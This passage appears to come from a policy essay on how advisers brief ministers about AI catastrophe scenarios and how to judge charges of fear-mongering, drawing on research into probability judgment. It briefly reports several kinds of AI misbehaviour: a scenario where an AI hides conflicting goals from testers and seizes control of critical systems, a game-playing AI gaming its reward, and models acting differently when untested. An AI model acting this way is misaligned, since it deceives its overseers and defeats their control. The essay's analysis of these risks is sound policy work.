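
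Lawmakers do not always want to discuss the scenario in front of them. A news story on Rep. Min's website describes a House roundtable on AI and American power with company executives and academics. One member asked whether AI-made pornography using a real person's likeness should be illegal. Another feared that an AI system with moral objections might stop soldiers from using lethal force, and a third raised energy use and the war with Iran. A briefer with only a story about extinction will have little to say to these members. Some critics would also object to the story itself. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accuses policymakers of "obsessing over science fiction" while they ignore slower harms.

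### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, because the detail must happen as well as everything else. Yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

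Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Another experiment in the same article avoids that problem and is closer to policy work. In 1982, 115 professional forecasters at a conference estimated the chance of certain events in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Another group considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave 0.47 per cent, more than three times as much. (Both figures are geometric means.)

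The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they might not have thought of. A scenario can therefore correct an estimate that was too low or create one that is too high. Asking for the probability of both the scenario and the broader outcome is the way to check. If a minister thinks the Take-Off scenario has a 10 per cent chance and a loss of control over AI by any route, including that one, has a 5 per cent chance, at least one of those figures must change.

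Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did.

### Fear and the size of the risk

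Frightened people may give little thought to how probable a danger is, a tendency Sunstein calls probability neglect. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid an imagined risk. The median amount to avoid losing $20 was $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median was $7 at 1 per cent and only $10 at 99 per cent.

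Rottenstreich and Hsee attributed the difference to emotion. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) suggested in *Valuing Money and Things* that it may instead arise because people can easily multiply $20 by 1 per cent but can't do the same with an electric shock. On either explanation, people are likely to neglect differences in the probability of human extinction, which is both frightening and hard to express in dollars. Someone who has just read a story about extinction might support a long pause in AI development whether the chance was 0.1 or 10 per cent, though that difference could determine whether the pause is worthwhile.

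### What people think "could" means

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he had thought they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

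Verbs can mislead in the same way. In *Can > Will*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková (2013) found that people who complete a sentence about what "can" happen tend to choose an extreme outcome, while people who read such a sentence tend to think the outcome fairly probable. An adviser might therefore pick the worst scenario in a set to show what AI can do, and a minister might conclude that it is about as likely as not.

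### Do officials do better?

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who had no staff, little time and nothing at stake. Officials can ask for a second opinion, and many know that the person briefing them wants something from them. But the conjunction fallacy and the confusion over wording probably do affect officials, because Tversky and Kahneman found the first among professional forecasters and Kent found the second among colleagues who wrote intelligence estimates for a living. The evidence that officials neglect probability when they are frightened is weaker, since it comes mainly from experiments with imaginary electric shocks.

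Two later studies tested decision-makers. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to several common errors, such as letting the wording of a choice change how much risk they would accept. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser asked national security professionals to judge proposed operations. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those given them in words.

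The second result is a reason to give officials a numerical probability when a defensible one exists. However, none of these studies used an AI scenario, and in the operations the professionals considered, going ahead was the risky choice. With AI, both restricting a technology and leaving it alone can look risky, so we cannot tell which a number would discourage.

### Preparing the briefing

Suppose an adviser wants to use Take-Off to help a minister decide whether to require electricity companies to keep the ability to run the grid without AI. The adviser could prepare the briefing in five steps.

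1. State the scenario's status in the first paragraph. For example: "This is one of five futures that GO-Science wrote to test policies. It has not estimated how likely any of them is, and all of them assume that the government does nothing new before 2030." If the adviser has a personal estimate, it belongs here too, labelled as such.

2. Give at least one contrasting future, at the same length and in the same detail, since the more detailed story may otherwise seem more probable. AI 2027's two endings are not enough of a contrast, because rapid progress leads to both. Slow Burn would do, since in that future companies give AI little autonomy and the requirement would bring little benefit.

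3. List the steps that must all hold. In Take-Off, AI has to automate AI research and accelerate progress. The leading system has to acquire goals that conflict with ours and hide them from its testers. Companies then have to give it control of critical systems, and people have to be unable to take that control back. The minister can put a figure on each step and multiply them, as Carlsmith did, but the adviser should also ask about other ways of losing control of the grid.

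4. Say what would show that the scenario is coming true, and what would count against it. This is difficult for the hidden goals, because in Take-Off the warning incidents look isolated and the repairs seem to work. Both a year with incidents and a year without them would fit the story. The adviser should therefore choose signs from the steps that people can observe, such as how much of their research AI companies have automated and how many grid operators can no longer work manually. Each sign needs a level and a date fixed beforehand.

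5. Tie the scenario to the decision. Manual control would help in Take-Off only if the companies kept it out of the AI system's reach. It would also help in Open Frontier, where rogue systems cause service outages, and in Augmented Growth, where many workers cannot cope when their AI fails. The minister can then compare the price of keeping trained staff and manual switches with the benefit in several futures, most of which do not involve a machine that wants to take over.

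Before the meeting ends, the adviser should ask the minister to write down how likely they now think Take-Off is. If the minister writes 60 per cent and the adviser meant to describe a remote danger, the adviser can correct the misunderstanding before the minister repeats it to the cabinet.

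## Judging the charge of fear-mongering

An adviser who describes an AI catastrophe to a minister, however carefully, may face the charge of fear-mongering. Critics use the word for at least four accusations, and each needs its own evidence:

| Accusation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The speaker overstates the danger | The likelihood, date or severity claimed goes beyond what the speaker's evidence supports |
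| The warning serves the speaker's interest | The speaker gains if people believe it, for example through rules that hurt rivals more |
| The warning draws attention from present harms | Concern, money or legislation for those harms falls after such warnings |
| The warning causes panic or fatigue | People act rashly, or stop responding to later warnings |

Of the accusations involved in a charge of fear-mongering, only overstatement concerns whether the warning is true. A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from fear, as when someone who sells smoke alarms warns about house fires.

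### Nature and Noema

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, who wants a very strong case before anyone sets such a danger aside, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editorial argued that talk of all-powerful machines distracts people, encourages countries to race, and serves the industry by letting company executives dominate the discussion, but it hardly discussed how likely extinction was. A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had objected to science fiction "dressed up as science".

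A longer essay in the magazine Noema, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, does discuss the likelihood. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction but call this "extremely unlikely". They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. In their view, AI does not compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep us alive, at least until machines could do everything from mining metals to building power stations. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

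This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is close, but a weaker reason to think it extremely unlikely. The argument assumes that the AI wants to survive and plans well enough to do so. A system with some other goal, or one that misjudged how much it needed us, might kill people anyway. In addition, the checkpoints protect us only if people stop at them, and each company that automates another factory will have commercial reasons to continue.

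Richards and colleagues compare AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on because it is improbable. The comparison works only if an AI catastrophe is about as improbable, which is the point in dispute. Their phrase "extremely unlikely" is also as vague as the British papers' "highly unlikely". If Richards and colleagues meant one in a hundred, many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction might agree with them about the likelihood and disagree only about what it justifies.

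### Sacks against Clark

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech about his fear of AI. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but when we do so we find "true creatures". He says he is "deeply afraid" and gives three main reasons:

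- Developers cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend. In 2016 he and Amodei described an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It went round in circles instead, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because it could collect more points that way.
- Newer models show more signs of knowing that they are AI systems.
- AI already writes some of the code that companies use to build the next AI.

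Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted a reply the next day. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

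Sacks accepts that AI could be dangerous. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article that takes his side, quotes him from May 2025 as calling widespread job losses and a superintelligence we can't control "legitimate things to worry about". He objected that people were exaggerating them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He has since warned that a company might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. So he and Clark agree that people could lose control of AI, but neither gives a probability.

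Clark overstates his case in places. He writes that a system which helps to design its successor will "surely" come to think independently about how it wants to be designed, but a few lines later he says only that he cannot rule this out. His comparison of AI to a creature is also loaded, since the tests he cites show that models sometimes behave as if they know what they are, which is much less than coming to life. But his requests are mild. He wants companies to listen to the public, and the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

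A suspicious reader would be more interested in Clark's statement that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". In context, he is urging people to prepare for a crisis by collecting information, but he is also saying that fear makes drastic laws easier to pass.

### Does Anthropic gain from its warnings?

According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing". Anthropic replied in full a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make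 no sense.

The exemption is good evidence against the charge as Sacks made it, because a company that wanted to burden startups would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. Anthropic could still seek an advantage over rivals of its own size, or over startups through other laws.

Two disputes in 2026 came closer to that question. In July, critics accused Anthropic of lobbying against open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with the models it sells. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* quotes Amodei's answer that the company "has never advocated for a ban". His answer doesn't rule out lobbying for milder restrictions, which could also help the company. In August, Sacks attacked a proposal for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American driving-licence offices known for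 long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of industries as a whole, but a slow approval process can still favour large companies, since a startup may run out of money while it waits. To judge whether a testing law amounts to capture, an aide should check who needs approval, how long it may take and whether small developers are exempt.

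On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It was the fiercest attack on the company that year, and it came from people who mostly believe Anthropic's warnings. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Tegmark signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic was therefore warning the public about the same process that it presented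 to investors as an advantage.

This charge of hypocrisy is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get more regulation, whereas the Center for AI Safety thinks the danger is real and accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills in California and New York. Both could be partly right if Anthropic wants rules that restrain its rivals more than itself, but showing that would require evidence from the amendments it requested. The company's conduct is also ambiguous evidence of what its leaders believe. People who did not believe their own warnings would race to build AI, but so might people who believed them and thought a less careful company would otherwise win.

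### What a motive can and cannot show

Critics on both the left and the right suspect the industry's motives. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* says many people suspect that forecasts of doom are meant to advertise AI's power before companies sell shares. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, thinks Anthropic uses fear to rig the industry's rules. Furedi's account of the millennium bug included a similar suspicion about consultants' fees.

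An expert's motive affects how much their warning should change our estimate of a danger. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is serious. A disinterested expert would warn us 90 per cent of the time if it were serious and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise our estimate to 25 per cent. An expert who profits from alarm might warn us 90 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. That warning is almost no evidence of serious danger, since it should raise our estimate only to about 11 per cent, but it gives us no reason to lower our estimate.

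In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that self-interest cannot explain the warnings. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before joining the technology industry. Several employees have quit to warn the public, and some risked a fortune by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

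These are strong reasons to think the people involved are sincere, but weaker reasons to think they are right, since sincere people can be wrong as a group and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. Alexander also claims outside experts are just as concerned as company staff, but he gives no comparable survey of the staff. Wilcox points out that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had looked spontaneous. Professional publicity makes the resignation less spontaneous, but Coxon probably still gave up shares.

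Self-interest may also distort one part of a warning more than another. A company selling shares gains if investors believe AI will improve quickly, but it gains much less, and may lose a great deal, if they believe AI will escape the company's control. So we should be most suspicious of a developer's forecasts of its own progress, even when they are part of a warning.

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. One of the Noema essay's four writers is a vice-president of Google. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Lee (2025) mentions in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups benefit from light regulation. Researchers who study present harms may compete for grants with those who study extinction. An adviser who discounts testimony from people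 with a stake has to do so on every side, and will then rely more on evidence that does not depend on trust, such as a test that outsiders can repeat.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

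They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

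The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the study's 69 hypothesis tests. The correction was needed because, if no effects existed, three or four of that many tests would still appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. The larger third experiment found no such fall, and its results are consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2 points.

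So reading a few alarming headlines probably does not make people care much less about present harms. But the critics worry mainly about competition for resources. Richards and colleagues argue that legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year and that funders have limited money. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee with little time has to choose between them. The participants also saw the headlines only once, while the public has heard such warnings for years.

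Richards and colleagues add that remedies can conflict. A law that stopped developers from releasing their models openly might reduce the danger from uncontrolled AI, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Surveys of concern cannot test this claim. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply to the charge of distraction that people can talk about present harms as well. Some laws do cover both, such as the EU's AI Act, which deals with discrimination and with the most powerful models. But the House of Lords committee made much the same charge against British ministers in 2024. Researchers could look for distraction among officials by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases on a present harm, such as biased hiring software, before and after a government took up the risk of extinction.

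### Panic

In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), Lee Clarke, the sociologist who recommends thinking about worst cases, reports that researchers who have studied floods, earthquakes, fires and other disasters over five decades have found that people rarely lose control. Most stay with their families and colleagues and help strangers, sometimes at great risk to themselves. Witnesses to a 1977 nightclub fire that killed 165 people in Kentucky, for example, described little of the selfish stampede that people tend to imagine. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess argue that officials who fear public panic can do harm themselves by withholding information that people need.

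This research is a good answer to anyone who wants to withhold a warning because the public would panic. It applies less directly to AI, since it concerns people who can see the danger, such as a fire or flood. A distant danger that nobody can run from is more likely to cause prolonged anxiety or a hasty law, and Clarke's evidence does not rule out either.

The journalist Andrew Sharp made a complaint of this milder kind after Coxon's resignation. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he calls anxiety about AI rational but describes ten days of public discussion as "absurd and irresponsible". To find out whether such episodes do lasting damage, researchers would have to survey the same people before a warning, soon after it and again some months later.

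### Fatigue and false alarms

People may also stop listening if warnings keep coming and nothing happens. In laboratory experiments for *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect something painful, then cancelled it. They reacted with less fear to the next warning.

Studies of real warnings have found mixed effects from false alarms. In 1996, two hurricanes prompted evacuation orders in South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents afterwards and found that the false alarms had little effect on people's decisions about leaving (*Crying Wolf*, 1998). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found that where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation (a typical amount of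 variation) higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people than otherwise expected.

The difference may arise because people can watch a hurricane on television for days and see that it nearly hit them, so they do not blame the forecaster. A tornado warning often ends without people seeing anything. AI warnings are similar, except that a tornado warning expires within the hour and many AI warnings never expire. Strictly speaking, someone who says only that AI "could" kill everyone cannot give a false alarm, but listeners may still treat ten years without a catastrophe as one.

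Speakers who warn of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can explain beforehand that, if the estimate is accurate, no catastrophe will follow in nine out of ten such cases. Otherwise they will look foolish in most of the cases where the estimate was right. Giving a date also helps, because the speaker can then return to the prediction and say what happened.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, write that talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, and say that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives campaigners a reason to choose other messages, though a message about jobs will not by itself persuade anyone that extinction is likely enough to justify a treaty. It is not evidence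 of fatigue, which would mean that people responded at first and then stopped.

### A fair test of a warning

Anyone can check the text of a warning immediately, whereas the speaker's motives are hard to establish and the warning's effects may take years to measure. Four questions are enough. Does the speaker give a likelihood or admit to not knowing it? Does the speaker describe a mechanism? Is the remedy in proportion to the evidence? Does the speaker say what would change their mind? These questions test whether the speaker has given listeners what they need to judge the warning, not whether the warning is true.

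Critics who warn of the consequences of regulation should face the same questions. The table applies them to Clark, to Richards and colleagues, and to Sacks's remarks about testing before release, as quoted in Freedom Bunker.

| Question | Clark | Richards and colleagues | Sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Cannot rule the danger out, but also says "surely" | "Extremely unlikely", with no figure | Presented as certain: "China's gonna win if we do this" |
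| Mechanism | AI that helps to design its successors develops its own wishes | AI needs people until machines run the whole economy | Models wait years for approval while China continues |
| Remedy in proportion | Yes: published data and public consultation | Mostly: some research, but no global priority | Doubtful: he rejects the regulator instead of asking for a time limit |
| What would change their mind | Not stated | Automated supply chains, or AI in control of weapons of mass destruction | Not stated |

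Richards and colleagues do best on the last question. Their checkpoints give readers something to look for, although they do not say how much automation would worry them. Sacks does worst on likelihood, because he treats one possible result of a law as inevitable, which is what he accuses Anthropic of doing with AI.

Clark could have repaired his essay in a few sentences by deleting "surely", saying that he did not know how likely the danger was, and naming a result that would reassure him. One such result would be several generations of more capable models that stopped pursuing unintended goals even when they had no sign that anyone was testing them.
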